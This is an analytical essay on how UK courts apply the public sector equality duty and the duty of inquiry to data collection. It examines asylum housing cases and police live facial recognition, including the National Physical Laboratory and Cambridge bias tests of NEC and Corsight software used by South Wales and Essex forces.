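Lambeth could not find out where displaced traffic would go without restricting some streets. South Wales Police could have tested whether its software made more mistakes about some groups without scanning the public, for instance by using volunteers or photographs of people whose race and sex it knew. The live deployments could not have shown this, because they kept no record of most passers-by. A false alert can also lead to a police officer stopping someone in the street, whereas a bad traffic scheme makes people late.

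A live trial of such software is easier to defend if it is meant to answer questions that only live use can answer, such as how well the cameras work at dusk or how often officers accept a wrong match. A force would need to do its laboratory testing first and then design the trial to collect data on those questions.

### The ordinary test for how much to find out

The general rule that an authority must take reasonable steps to inform itself comes from a 1970s dispute over schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council dropped its predecessor's plan to replace the local grammar schools with comprehensives. The Education Secretary ordered it to carry out the plan because he considered the council to be acting unreasonably. The House of Lords ruled against him because he did not have the material to justify that conclusion.

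Later judges gave authorities a lot of freedom under this test. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* (Tomlinson, Meers and Somers-Joce, 2023) traces the modern version to a 2014 case about the remains of Richard III, which is why lawyers speak of the *Plantagenet* principles. Even if further inquiries would have been sensible or desirable, a court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had the information it needed. The authority, not the court, decides how to inquire and how intensively. It does not have to consider facts that emerged after its decision, unless it should have known them at the time.

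Claimants sometimes win on this ground. In 2021 the High Court ruled against Birmingham City Council, which had decided to compulsorily purchase a woman's property without inspecting the inside or asking for documents about whether anyone lived there. The judge held that no rational authority could have thought its inquiries were enough. Tomlinson and his colleagues found other successful claims in planning, homelessness, asylum housing and tax.

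They focus mainly on what they call data gaps, where a public body never collects information that would show how its system is working. They argue that the *Tameside* duty covers a decision not to collect such data, and even a failure to think about collecting it, although they concede that claims about whole systems are harder to win. They add that digital systems have made data much cheaper to collect. An authority could once reasonably have declined to go through thousands of paper files to compare groups, but it would find that refusal harder to defend if its software could produce the comparison in an afternoon.

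### How the equality duty can require more

Judges have disagreed about whether section 149 makes this test stricter. In 2021 the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants complained that the Home Office had not collected enough data about the effects of a cut-off date for certain immigration applications. Mrs Justice Lieven refused permission for the claim. She accepted that a duty of inquiry must be inherent in section 149, but said a court could enforce it only on *Wednesbury* grounds, which she called "a necessarily high test".

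Three years later, in *The King (on the application of) DXK v The Secretary of State* (2024), a deputy High Court judge, Paul Bowen KC, took a different view. He agreed that the authority has a discretion over what information to obtain, but said that the purpose of section 149, official guidance from the equality regulator and the facts of the case can all narrow it. A court may therefore intervene over missing equality evidence where it would not under *Tameside* alone. Somers-Joce and Tomlinson, in *When Are Public Bodies Legally Required to Proactively Collect Data?*, take this to mean that judges will examine such decisions more closely when equality is at stake.

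The two positions may be closer than they look. *Tameside* requires an authority to ask the right question, and section 149 changes what that question is. Suppose an official has to find a flat for one pregnant woman. Her medical notes and a list of vacancies may be all the information a reasonable official needs. Section 149 adds the question of whether pregnant women as a group do worse under the system than other people. A reasonable official could hardly expect to answer that from one woman's notes, because it requires a comparison. On this view the test is still reasonableness, but an authority will find it harder to pass with information about individuals only.

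The equality duty still does not require statistics in every case. The EHRC, the equality regulator, explains in *The Public Sector Equality Duty and data protection* (2024) that the general duty does not explicitly require authorities to collect equality information, but they must understand how their policies affect people with protected characteristics. It advises them to collect the minimum they need and to consider whether they could learn the same thing with less risk to privacy. They can also use national studies and reports on their sector. A run of cases about asylum housing shows most clearly how these principles work in practice.

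### Disabled asylum seekers

In *Regina (DMA and others) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2020), the High Court heard a case brought by five destitute people whose asylum claims had been refused and who were waiting for the Home Office to consider further submissions. The law barred them from working or claiming ordinary benefits. The Home Office accepted that it had to house them. Under its own guidance, this should have happened within days, but the claimants waited between 45 days and nine months. One of them, AA, was seriously ill and disabled.

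Private companies provided the housing under contract. The Home Office's system for monitoring them did not work properly, and the department was still claiming very high performance until the hearing in July 2020. It did not monitor how many of the people waiting were disabled.

AA's lawyers argued that the Home Office could not have due regard to disabled people's needs if it did not monitor what happened to them. Mr Justice Knowles said that this went "to the heart of things". He relied on the passage in *Brown*, the post office case, about an authority's need to take steps to gather relevant information. Staff at four organisations, including the Refugee Council, also gave statements describing how the system failed to identify disabled people's needs or share information about them, and the Home Office did not answer that evidence.

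Its barrister argued that the system was capable of working, and that officials could readily detect any problems without a formal equality impact assessment. Knowles disagreed, because nobody was collecting the data that would reveal them. The Home Office also pointed to contract terms requiring the companies to meet residents' needs, and to a policy of prioritising urgent health cases. Knowles found that these provisions did not appear to be working generally and that the officials had not known this.

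He thought monitoring had two purposes. It would let officials notice that a particular person was still waiting and act, and it would show whether the system as a whole took longer to house disabled people. If so, the Home Office would need to find out why and, where appropriate, put it right.

The Home Office complained that the claimants had no comprehensive record of how many similar cases there were. Knowles said that the claimants could not have compiled one, even with experienced lawyers, but that the Home Office could, and that if it could not, this supported the claimants' argument about monitoring. The Court of Appeal had given South Wales Police a similar answer four months earlier. In both cases, the authority gained little by pointing to missing evidence that only it could have collected.

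### Pregnant women and new mothers

DXK was a pregnant woman whose asylum claim the Home Office had refused. She spent 105 days in initial accommodation, usually a single hotel room, before the Home Office moved her to longer-term housing in January 2021. That ended her personal complaint, but the judge let her challenge how the system treated pregnant women and new mothers in general.

The evidence showed that delays affected these women disproportionately. According to Landmark Chambers' *Home Office's failure to collect and monitor data on asylum accommodation*, the judge traced part of the problem to the contracts. The companies were paid a fixed sum per person regardless of housing costs, so they had no financial reason to prioritise women with greater needs. They could also miss the deadline in 2% of cases without penalty. After the first Covid-19 lockdown, the Home Office changed its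 policy so that vulnerable people no longer had a deadline or any other means of getting priority.

The Home Office argued that *DMA* was different because it concerned people at risk of sleeping on the street. Bowen was not persuaded. Long stays in a hotel room could endanger women's health during pregnancy and harm mothers and small children afterwards, and large numbers of women were affected. Persey (2024), in *Asylum accommodation and the Public Sector Equality Duty*, lists the data that the Home Office admitted it did not collect:

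- how many pregnant women and new mothers it had assessed as needing accommodation;
- how long it took, after deciding that a woman was eligible, to ask a contractor to house her;
- how long the contractor then took to move her.

Bowen found no evidence that officials had actively considered whether they needed such statistics to meet the duty. They had planned to introduce monitoring, evidently because they thought it would help, but then dropped the plan, and no evidence explained why. They had introduced a new log of vulnerable people, but it did not produce statistics, so they could not tell whether pregnant women were being housed sooner as a result.

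The judge said that an authority must always consider what equality evidence it needs, and that merely filling in a standard equality form does not count as doing so. He did not say that every authority must always collect statistics, but he concluded that only statistics would do in this case. He ordered the Home Office to collect them and let it choose the method. Somers-Joce and Tomlinson call this a firm stance, because the need for statistically meaningful data leaves an authority less choice of method than the order suggests.

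### The Court of Appeal reads the data cases narrowly

In November 2025, the Court of Appeal considered how far this line of cases went in an appeal by Enfield council. The council awards points to people on its housing list under a scheme it adopted in 2020 after an equality impact assessment. RR, whose wife had been severely injured in a car accident, received 200 points because the family was homeless. The scheme barred homeless families from receiving extra points for low or medium health needs. RR argued that the council was in breach because it did not keep statistics on disabled households.

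Lewis found no fault with the council's consideration of equality when it adopted the scheme, and RR's lawyers had not suggested any. They were challenging a later review of the family's points. The reviewing officer had considered the wife's health and the argument that the scheme was discriminatory, but the council had to allocate housing according to its scheme, so statistics would not have changed the officer's answer.

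Lewis read *DMA* and *DXK* as cases about a minister who had a duty to house people and relied on contractors to do it. She needed information to know whether the contractors were housing people on time, and whether disabled people waited longer. In his view, neither judge had decided that section 149 contained a general duty to monitor. He called collecting statistics good practice, and accepted that an authority reviewing a policy may find that it lacks the information to consider equality properly because it never collected any.

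He did not discuss Bowen's statement that the equality duty narrows an authority's discretion, so it still stands, but only as the view of one deputy High Court judge. A claimant relying on it must now link the missing data to a function the authority was exercising.

### LGBT+ asylum seekers

In February 2026 the High Court applied this approach in *ACN*. The claimant, a bisexual man who had fled persecution in Cameroon, had been told he would be housed at Napier Barracks, a former army site. The Home Office never moved him there and granted him asylum before the hearing, but the court allowed the wider challenge to continue. He argued that the Home Office should keep statistics on LGBT+ people it placed at large sites or in shared hotel rooms.

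Mr Justice Poole dismissed the claim. According to Solicitors Journal's *ACN v Secretary of State*, he found that the Home Office decided case by case where each person should live, and that no blanket rule placed LGBT+ people in shared rooms or kept them out. Sexual orientation alone did not make someone a "vulnerable person" under the asylum regulations. The claimant had no evidence that the policy affected LGBT+ people disproportionately, and statistics would not help an official decide whether a particular man could safely share a room. The claimant's lawyers said that monitoring would show whether the policy was "working for" LGBT+ people, but Poole held that this was not one of the aims in section 149.

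Members of 1 Crown Office Row, a barristers' chambers, acted for the Home Office. Their summary emphasises that the judge found it difficult to identify any statistic that would change the policy or how officials applied it.

The point about the lack of evidence is open to the objection that defeated South Wales Police, since statistics are one way an authority discovers a disproportionate effect. For example, it might have mattered how often LGBT+ residents asked to leave shared rooms because they felt unsafe, compared with other residents. But in *Bridges* there was expert evidence that facial recognition technology could be biased. Poole had no comparable evidence, and his second reason did not depend on its absence.

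That second reason explains most of the difference between the cases. In *DMA* and *DXK*, the Home Office was supposed to house people by a certain time. With figures, it could have seen whether it was failing one group more than others, and changed the order of priority or put pressure on the contractors. In *ACN*, the judge could not see what officials would do differently if they had the figures. Enfield's reviewing officer had no power to act differently. So a claimant seeking data does best to name the missing figure and the decision it could change. Evidence that the group already does worse makes the case much stronger. Persey expects courts to be more willing to require statistics where a system deals with large numbers of vulnerable people.

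Police software that applies one threshold to everyone who walks past is closer to *DMA* and *DXK* than to *ACN*. A difference in error rates between groups can be seen only in aggregate, and a force that knew about it could raise the threshold, use the cameras elsewhere or buy another product. Officers consider each alert individually, as the Home Office considers each asylum seeker, but that check was no defence in *Bridges*, and it does not reveal that the software produces too many alerts for one group.

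### When a change to software should reopen an assessment

None of these cases concerned a software update, so what follows is inference from them. The nearest precedent is *Ward v Hillingdon* (Court of Appeal, 2019), which Lewis used as his example. Hillingdon council required people to have lived in the borough for ten years before they could join its housing list. The court found no breach of section 149 when the council adopted the scheme in 2013. By the time the council amended it in 2016, someone had pointed out its effect on people from abroad, such as refugees, and the council breached the duty by not considering them. The duty applied again to the new decision, and the council had to consider what it had learned since 2013.

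Signing a contract for software that an authority will use on the public is the kind of decision Arden had in mind in 2006. The authority also has the most bargaining power before it signs. A police force can refuse to buy unless the manufacturer hands over test results by race and sex, and it can make disclosure a term of the contract. South Wales Police asked its supplier for assurances only after buying the product.

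An authority that already owns software should consider equality again before piloting it on real people, because using the software is a further step. *Sheakh* may allow the authority to leave some questions open and use the pilot to answer them. Continuing or expanding the use afterwards is a new decision, and the authority should have the pilot's results before making it. If the pilot has produced no information about different groups, the authority will still lack that information and will find it harder to justify not having it.

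A changed threshold is the clearest case for investigating again after purchase, because the authority makes the change itself and the change directly alters the number of errors. It can also alter the gap between groups. Suppose a police force uses facial recognition software at a setting where the false positive identification rate is 0.02% for white people and 0.03% for Black people. If 10,000 people from each group walk past, the software wrongly flags two white people and three Black people. The force then lowers the threshold to catch more suspects, and the rates become 0.1% and 0.4%. The software now wrongly flags 10 white people and 40 Black people. An assessment based on the old figures would be seriously misleading about the new setting.

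If the supplier has retrained or replaced the face-matching software, earlier tests describe a product that the authority no longer uses. A security patch or a redesigned screen is unlikely to matter. When the authority chooses to install the new version, *Ward* applies fairly naturally. When the supplier updates the software remotely, the authority may argue that it has made no decision, and that *RR* imposes no duty to monitor a policy it lawfully adopted. That argument is weaker than it sounds, because Enfield's officer had to apply the scheme as it stood, while a police force chooses whether to use its cameras each time it sends them out, and each deployment is an exercise of its functions. A careful authority would avoid the argument by requiring its supplier to give notice of any change to the matching software, with new test results.

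A police force may buy facial recognition software to look for people wanted on warrants, then later use it to find missing children or watch the entrance to a protest. The new use changes whose faces pass the cameras and the consequences of a mistake. The force could reuse its test results if the software and settings were the same, but it would have to reconsider what errors would mean for the people now affected. If it had tested the system only on adults, for example, it would know little about its accuracy on children.

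An authority can also learn something new about a system it has not changed. The EHRC's technical guidance, which Tomlinson and his colleagues quote, advises decision-makers to "remain alert to new evidence" of possible discrimination and to act on it. In *Ward* the information mattered because the council then made a fresh decision. A police force that read a credible report of bias in its software and kept using the software would be making repeated decisions with that knowledge, and would probably be in breach if it did not look into the report.

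Scottish and Welsh authorities have less room for argument because they must assess revised policies and practices as well as new ones. According to the EHRC's guidance, Welsh authorities must also monitor the impact of their policies. It is debatable whether a software update or a changed threshold counts as a revised "practice", though a changed threshold looks like one.

A claimant in England would have the most difficulty against an authority that assessed its software properly, kept the same version and settings for years, and heard nothing to cause concern. The people passing the cameras might have changed over that time, changing the number of errors each group suffers. After *RR*, the authority could say that it had no separate duty to keep checking. The continuing breach in *Bridges* would not help the claimant much, because South Wales Police had never made a proper assessment.

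## What evidence can show about bias in a tool

A police force that accepts its duty to investigate still has to collect evidence that can show whether the tool is biased. South Wales Police had counted its alerts by race and sex, and Dominic Edgell, the constable who did the counting, said he had seen no bias. But those figures could not have revealed bias, however biased the software was. Researchers have since run far better tests of police facial recognition, and their results are less clear-cut than either the forces or the campaigners tend to suggest.

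### Why counting the alerts was not enough

Edgell reviewed the deployments from just after the Champions League final of June 2017 until June 2018. The software raised 290 alerts in that period, and the Court of Appeal recorded how they divided:

| | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 64 | 124 | 66% |
| Women | 18 | 84 | 82% |
| Total | 82 | 208 | 72% |

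He classed 98.5% of the people in the false alerts, and 98% of those in the correct ones, as "white north European".

When the software flagged a woman, it was more often wrong than when it flagged a man. That matters to an officer deciding how far to trust an alert. But the share of alerts that are false depends partly on how many wanted people walk past. If very few wanted women did, most alerts for women would be false even if the software was equally good at recognising men and women.

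The false positive identification rate matters more to an innocent passer-by. To calculate it, the force would have had to divide the false alerts for each sex by the number of people of that sex it had scanned, and it did not know those numbers. Suppose it had scanned 60,000 men and 20,000 women. The rates would be 0.21% for men and 0.42% for women, so an innocent woman would be twice as likely to set off an alert. If the same alerts had come from scanning 40,000 of each, the rates would be 0.31% for men and 0.21% for women, so an innocent man would be more likely to set one off. The two rates would be equal if about 60% of the crowd were men, which is quite possible outside a football match and less likely in a shopping street.

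The figures on race have the same problem. Of the 208 false alerts, about 205 involved white people and three involved anyone else. If the force scanned 100,000 people and 5,000 of them were not white, the software wrongly flagged white people more often than others (0.22% against 0.06%). If only 1,000 were not white, it wrongly flagged white people less often (0.21% against 0.30%). Three alerts are also too few for a reliable rate, since one more would have raised it by a third.

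Although the system deleted unmatched faces immediately, the force kept the ordinary CCTV footage for 31 days and could have counted the men and women in a sample of it. The count would have been rough, and guesses about people's race from the footage would have been even less reliable.

Edgell noticed that many of the false alerts for women matched passers-by with just two faces on the watchlist. The supplier calls such a person a "lamb", meaning someone with features so generic that many other people resemble them. The force could have removed those two photographs, which may have caused some of the false alerts. Alert records are good for finding problems like this, but they cannot show whether the software makes more mistakes about one group than another.

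### The dispute over training data

Anil Jain, Bridges's expert, focused on the photographs the manufacturer had used to train the software. He explained that if the photographs include too few people from some group, the system may raise too many false alerts for that group or miss too many of its members. He said that confirming whether a system was biased would require knowing, at a minimum, how many men and women and how many people of different races were in the photographs.

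The force answered with a statement from Paul Roberts, who had been in charge of facial recognition products at NEC's British subsidiary. He said that Jain had described facial recognition software in general, and that the description was not accurate for NeoFace Watch. According to Roberts, NEC trained its algorithm in laboratories and released a new version about once a year, with no further training on customers' premises. He said that the exact make-up, scale and sources of the training images were commercially sensitive, but that they included roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide spectrum of ethnicities from different regions of the world.

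Jain replied in January 2019 that this was not enough to establish that the algorithm was unbiased.

Roberts gave a rough proportion of men and women in the training images but none for any ethnic group. A collection with very few Black faces could still cover a wide spectrum of ethnicities. Even an exact breakdown would have been only indirect evidence about bias, because balanced training images do not guarantee equal error rates.

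The judges thought the manufacturer's wish for confidentiality might be understandable, but held that it did not excuse the force. If a supplier's secrecy were an excuse, an authority could protect itself in court by choosing a secretive supplier.

Testing the software on volunteers requires only the finished product, not the training images. The manufacturer's secrecy was therefore an even weaker excuse than the court supposed when it wrote as though secrecy had prevented anyone from testing the software.

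### How the National Physical Laboratory tested the NEC software

In August 2021, a year after the judgment, the Metropolitan Police obtained Home Office funding for a test of this kind. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's national measurement institute, carried it out for the Metropolitan and South Wales forces. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reports the design and results.

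In July and August 2022, 405 people walked repeatedly past police cameras during five real deployments, four in central London and one in Queen Street, Cardiff. Most came from agencies that supply acting extras, and police cadets made up most of the youngest group. They reported their own age, gender and ethnicity, and each had a barcode that staff scanned after every walk, so the researchers knew who had passed and when. The police did not put any of them on the live watchlists.

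The researchers saved the video and later ran it through version 4 of NEC's software. They measured the true positive identification rate with a watchlist that included the volunteers' photographs. For the false positive identification rate, they used a watchlist of about 178,000 custody photographs, all of other people, so any alert for a volunteer was a mistake. This list had equal numbers of men and women from Asian, Black and white groups.

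No force uses a watchlist anywhere near that size. NPL needed one because false alerts are rare, and a test with an ordinary watchlist might have produced none and so revealed nothing about differences between groups. While false alerts remain rare, their number rises roughly in proportion to the size of the watchlist, so the researchers could scale the results down. At the manufacturer's default threshold of 0.6, about 0.3% of walks set off a false alert. For a watchlist of 10,000, that becomes 0.017%, or one in 6,000. The software recognised the volunteers on 89% of their walks. Earlier versions had recognised about 72% and wrongly flagged about one person in 1,000.

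At a threshold of 0.56, the software wrongly flagged 33 volunteers, of whom 22 were Black, eight Asian and three white, although white volunteers accounted for 45% of the walks. NPL called the difference between ethnic groups statistically significant, meaning that it would be unlikely to arise by chance if ethnicity made no difference. At 0.64, the software produced no false alerts for any group.

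At a setting of 0.6, the software wrongly flagged seven people, four of them Asian, three Black and none white. Mansfield reports no statistically significant imbalance at that setting. But if ethnicity made no difference, seven people picked at random according to each ethnic group's share of the walks would include no white person only about 1.5% of the time. A pattern noticed afterwards in seven people is weak evidence, but the same pattern appears clearly at 0.58 and 0.56. NPL also warned that if a force's settings allow more false alerts, these will probably fall disproportionately on Black and Asian people.

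The software recognised Black women on 83% of their walks and the other groups on about 90%. The chance of a gap that large arising at random was 5.1%, just above the 5% limit NPL had set, so NPL classed the gap as not significant. A police officer who read only that the software was equitable by gender and ethnicity at a face-match threshold of 0.6 would not learn how close the result was to that limit.

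The study shows that Edgell's force could have found out whether its software was biased. It does not show whether the software was biased when it scanned Bridges in 2017, because NEC had changed it before the study. The study also shows that an officer who lowers the threshold to catch more suspects may create a racial difference that hardly existed at the higher setting. Mansfield recommended a threshold of 0.6 or above where operations allowed it.

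### What Essex Police relied on when it bought its software

Essex Police chose a different product, made by the Israeli company Corsight and supplied by Digital Barriers. *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026) sets out what the force knew and when. Jennings is the detective superintendent who authorises the deployments, and his document is the fourth version of an assessment the force began in 2023.

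During procurement the force asked for independent tests of bias, and the supplier provided results from two American government bodies, both from 2022. This was already better than South Wales Police had managed, since it asked only after Bridges had sued. One set came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which measures how often software wrongly declares that photographs of two different people show the same person. Jennings gives these rates for Corsight's algorithm:

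- white men, 0.0010;
- Black men, 0.0007;
- white women, 0.0005;
- Black women, 0.0011.

He subtracts the lowest rate from the highest, gets 0.0006, and reports that this was the smallest such difference of any algorithm submitted. Dividing the highest rate by the lowest shows that the software made the mistake 2.2 times as often with Black women as with white women. Both calculations are correct, and a decision-maker ought to have both to see that the extra errors were few and that they fell on Black women.

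The source of the figures is also in doubt. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* reports that NIST held no information to support the accuracy figures Corsight had cited, or Corsight's claim to have essentially the least biased algorithm. Critics raised this in May 2025, and also said an earlier version of the assessment had relied on tests of other companies' software. The February 2026 version still repeats the claim. A force can easily avoid this kind of dispute by getting the results from the body that did the testing.

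The force then ran its own trial over two days in July 2024, using officers of different ages, sexes and ethnicities. It recorded no false alerts at a threshold of 0.45 and concluded that the software was safe at that setting. NPL later estimated that, at that threshold and with a watchlist of 1,800, the software wrongly flags one person in 8,300. A trial with some officers over two days would almost certainly have produced no false alerts, whether or not the software was biased. Sensibly, the force set the threshold higher, at 0.55, and kept it there. (Its documents sometimes write this as 55.)

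### Two studies of the same software

Essex Police commissioned University of Cambridge researchers to test the system in the street. In February 2025, 188 actors walked past cameras on marked police vans in Chelmsford. Wilding and Booth, in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, report that the system correctly identified about half of the people on the watchlist. It recognised men more often than women, and Black participants significantly more often than others. According to Jennings, if 100 Black people and 100 white people on the watchlist walked past, it would recognise about ten more of the Black people.

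The two accounts of the Cambridge study differ on false alerts. Jennings writes that "disparity doesn't exist in incorrect identification". Wilding and Booth say that false alerts were very rare, but that four of the six people the system misidentified were Black, in a sample that was about a quarter Black. The researchers thought this "unlikely to be due to chance alone". If six people were picked at random from that sample, at least four would be Black only about 4% of the time, which supports the researchers' view. Six people are a small basis for any conclusion, but the assessment should have mentioned these cases.

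The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports the other study. NPL reused the video and photographs from 2022, with 401 of the volunteers and a very large watchlist of about 180,000. At a threshold of 55, the software recognised people on 89% of their walks. The table gives the false positive identification rates with that watchlist.

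| Threshold | False alerts | People wrongly flagged | Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 48 | 27 | 0.71% | 3.52% | 0.12% |
| 50 | 21 | 10 | 0.20% | 1.71% | 0.00% |
| 55 | 7 | 3 | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.00% |
| 60 | 2 | 1 | 0.00% | 0.18% | 0.00% |

NPL considered the software equitable at thresholds of 55 and 60, and at higher settings where it found no false alerts. Jennings lists 55, 60 and 65. At 50 and below, the differences between groups were statistically significant, and NPL's verdict depended on the size of the watchlist. With 18,000 images at a threshold of 50, NPL expected the software to flag about one innocent Black woman in 375. It judged this not equitable because the rate exceeded the ceiling of one in 1,000 that the College of Policing, which issues guidance to forces, suggests for most operations. With 1,800 images, the expected rate fell to about one in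 3,700, and NPL judged the same setting equitable.

So "equitable" here is a judgment about consequences as well as a measurement. It allows one group to suffer more false alerts than another as long as false alerts remain rare enough. That may be a reasonable policy, but a chief constable who adopts it is making a choice about equality and needs to know that. Jennings refers to a "national and legal requirement" for false alerts, but the Court of Appeal never set a figure. The guideline is also generous. Essex Police scanned 39,401 faces in Southend on one day in October 2024, so a rate of one in 1,000 would have allowed 39 false alerts.

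At 55, the threshold Essex uses, all seven false alerts involved three people, and NPL said the number was too small to reveal any variation between groups. Its failure to find a difference therefore does not show that there was none. The rates at 45 and 50 are better evidence of how the software behaves, and they show false alerts concentrated on Black people, especially Black women. A decision-maker could still reasonably choose 55, because very few people of any group would set off a false alert at that threshold.

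The two studies agree more than the headlines suggested. NPL also found that the software recognised Black men most often (94%) and white men least often (86%), but classed the variation as not significant. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* reasonably presents this as a disagreement over statistical significance. It is harder to explain why the software recognised Cambridge's actors only about half the time but NPL's volunteers nearly nine times in ten. The watchlist photographs may explain some of the gap. NPL used well-lit, high-resolution, custody-style photographs taken on the same day as the walks, and police rarely have photographs like that of wanted people.

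### Why Essex Police stopped, and why it started again

The force has given two reasons for stopping its use of the system on 26 August 2025. It says publicly that the Cambridge study had identified potential bias, so it paused its use while it waited for NPL's report and worked with the supplier. Jennings also lists the pause among the responses to Cambridge, but elsewhere in the same document he says it followed three false alerts in nine days. One matched a passer-by with a tiny, poor image that the system should have rejected. Another scored 55.19, just over the threshold. The third matched someone with a side-on photograph of a missing child and scored 75.46, so no threshold the force was considering would have prevented it.

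The public learned of the pause only when the data protection regulator published an audit. Both reasons may well be true, but they call for different remedies. Rejecting poor photographs, as the software now does, should reduce false alerts of the kind the force had in August, though it does not correct a system that recognises wanted Black people more often than wanted white people.

The force took that problem to its supplier, which said it had changed the algorithm to reduce the disparity. The force also consulted the Essex Data Ethics Committee, which advises public services in the county. According to ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025), members advised the force not to ignore either study, to ask the two research teams together why their results differed, and to test the software for the community in Essex. Paul Taylor, the police's chief scientific adviser, advised against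 setting the threshold below 50 unless the need was exceptional. He also advised against going above 55, because the system would then miss too many dangerous people. The force kept the threshold at 55.

This is a much more serious inquiry than the one in *Bridges*. Its weakest point is the change to the algorithm, because Essex Police's public account describes no separate test of the altered software. The force may therefore be relying on two studies of a version it has replaced and on the supplier's word that the new version is better. Its new operating procedure ordinarily requires a threshold at which testers have detected no bias, but lets the authorising officer lower it for a particular operation if he or she records the reasons (Essex Police, 2026).

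The force also draws reassurance from its live results. Before the pause it had scanned nearly 2.6 million faces and recorded four false alerts. At the rate NPL estimated for a watchlist of 1,800, it would have recorded about 45. NPL's figure rests on only three people, so it could be far off, or the force may not be counting false alerts that its operators spotted and dismissed. Biometric Update reports that in 22 deployments since the restart the force has scanned 353,000 faces and received 173 alerts, or one per 2,000 faces, compared with one per 7,400 before. The new software, longer watchlists or busier places may explain the increase, but the totals don't show which.

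Essex Police now reviews its alerts and arrests every quarter by age, gender and ethnicity. The review can reveal an unusual run of false alerts, as Edgell's did. Like Edgell's, it cannot establish that the system treats groups alike, because the force cannot know who walked past the cameras. The force also does not normally record the ethnic make-up of its watchlists.

Other forces may be tempted to use the Essex evidence. In January, Kent Police (2026) listed the same supplier-provided American results in its assessment and described an equitability assessment by Professor Peter Fussey as "completed for Essex". A month later, Essex's assessment listed the date of that work as still to be agreed.

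### Searches of the police database

Police also use facial recognition after the event, in retrospective searches. An officer submits a still image, perhaps from a shop's CCTV, and the software returns the most similar faces from a database of known people. In December 2025 the Home Office published a test of the algorithm that forces use to search the Police National Database, an intelligence system they share. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) introduces the test, and the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports it in full. The laboratory found that the tool, which was already in national use, was biased, and that its wrong results affected Black and Asian people more than white people.

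The earlier study of NEC's software helps explain how a retrospective tool can look excellent and still have this fault. Mansfield also tested that software on retrospective searches. For every image he submitted, it ranked the right person first among more than 178,000 faces. Its true positive identification rate was therefore 100% for every group, and he judged it equitable for this use.

But Mansfield could only get a right answer when the person was in the database. An officer searching for an unknown burglar does not know whether the burglar is in it. With no threshold, the software returns a list anyway, and if the burglar is missing from the database, everyone on the list is innocent of that burglary. When Mansfield ran the searches without the volunteers' own photographs, the software returned wrong matches scoring 0.56 or higher for 17 volunteers. An officer is more likely to believe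 a match with a high score. Eleven of the 17 volunteers were Black and two were white, although white volunteers accounted for 46% of the searches.

A mistake of this kind can be harder to correct than one in the street, where a passer-by can show identification and leave. Wilding and Booth describe how police arrested a man for a burglary in a city 100 miles away, which he had never visited, after retrospective software confused him with another man of south Asian heritage. One arrest does not establish an error rate, but it shows who is harmed by the errors.

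On the same day, the Home Office published a summary of NPL's test of an algorithm from another company, Idemia. The Home Office intends to use the algorithm in a new national matching service, and NPL tested it before public use, as the Court of Appeal wanted.

### Who is harmed by which error

False alerts mainly harm people who are not on the watchlist, because officers may stop them. Essex Police calls this the central national concern, and NPL agrees that false alerts generally matter more to the person affected than missed identifications. False alerts can also harm someone on the watchlist who was elsewhere, because the police may wrongly record that person as having been at the scene.

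The true positive identification rate matters to people on the watchlist, and it is less obvious who gains when that rate differs by race. If the system recognises wanted Black people more often than wanted white people, a Black suspect is more likely to face arrest than a white suspect wanted for the same thing. Matt Bland, one of the Cambridge researchers, thought this needed further investigation. The objection is that the law would be enforced more strictly against one race, not that wanted people have a right to escape. Essex Police described the algorithm as "more effective at identifying Black males", which makes the difference sound like an advantage.

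Watchlists also include missing people and people at risk of harm, who benefit from being recognised. For them, a lower rate for women or white people would make the police less likely to find a missing woman or white child. The same gap can therefore disadvantage different groups, depending on why people are on the list. An assessment has to deal with these cases separately, because a single accuracy figure would hide the difference.

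### What the tests leave out

The ethnic mix of a watchlist can change which group a tool is biased against. Mansfield estimated false alert rates for the same software and volunteers with two imaginary watchlists, each with an ethnic mix that matched a force's arrests. With a London list of 10,000 and a threshold of 0.56, Black women had the highest rate, one in 920, while the rate for white men was one in 5,800. With a South Wales list of 1,000 and the same threshold, white men had the highest rate, one in 32,000, while the rate for Black women was below one in 100,000. This is probably because software mostly confuses people with others of the same sex and ethnicity, so groups that make up more of the list get more false alerts. These estimates rest on very few high scores, but they are a good reason for a force to record the make-up of its own watchlists.

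Street conditions also affect accuracy. In NPL's first study, the software recognised volunteers on 91% of walks when the area in front of the cameras was quiet, and on 85% when it was crowded. On the busiest day it recognised people under 170 cm tall only 77% of the time, against 91% for taller people, probably because others were blocking the camera's view. Women and teenagers are shorter on average, so a crowded site may disadvantage them regardless of how the software processes faces. In Cardiff the cameras failed in 33-degree heat, and the replacement recognised people less well until the researchers reprocessed the video with different settings, which police could not do during a live operation.

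The tests also do not cover everyone the duty protects. NPL compared Asian, Black and white people, and left out people of mixed or other ethnicity so that those three groups would be larger. It did not compare results for disabled people with facial differences or people who have changed their gender presentation, although Jennings recognises that the software may work less well for both. The researchers left out the officers who check each alert, so the tests do not show whether those officers correct the software's mistakes equally well for every group.

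Finally, a force chooses where to send its vans. Suppose its software wrongly flags one person in 6,000, whatever their race, and scans 1.2 million people in a year. It will raise about 200 false alerts. If 10% of the people scanned are Black, about 20 of those alerts will involve Black people. If the force sends its vans to districts where 40% of passers-by are Black, about 80 will. The software's error rate is the same for every race in both cases, so no laboratory test of the software would reveal the difference.

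## How closely judges examine an assessment

Essex Police had two studies of the same software, which differed on whether a racial difference was statistically significant. If someone sued the force for switching its cameras back on, a judge would ask whether the people who took the decision knew about both studies, understood what they meant for Black passers-by, and considered that with an open mind. If they had, the judge would leave the decision to them and would not rule on which study was right.

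### What judges check and what they leave alone

In *Baker* (2008), Traveller families wanted permission to live in caravans on green belt land in Bromley. A planning inspector refused without mentioning section 71, the race equality duty then in force. The Court of Appeal upheld the refusal. Lord Justice Dyson said that the duty did not oblige anyone to achieve a result, and that a court should ask whether the decision-maker had "in substance" had due regard to the aims in the statute. The inspector had met this test by considering the disadvantages the families faced as Travellers.

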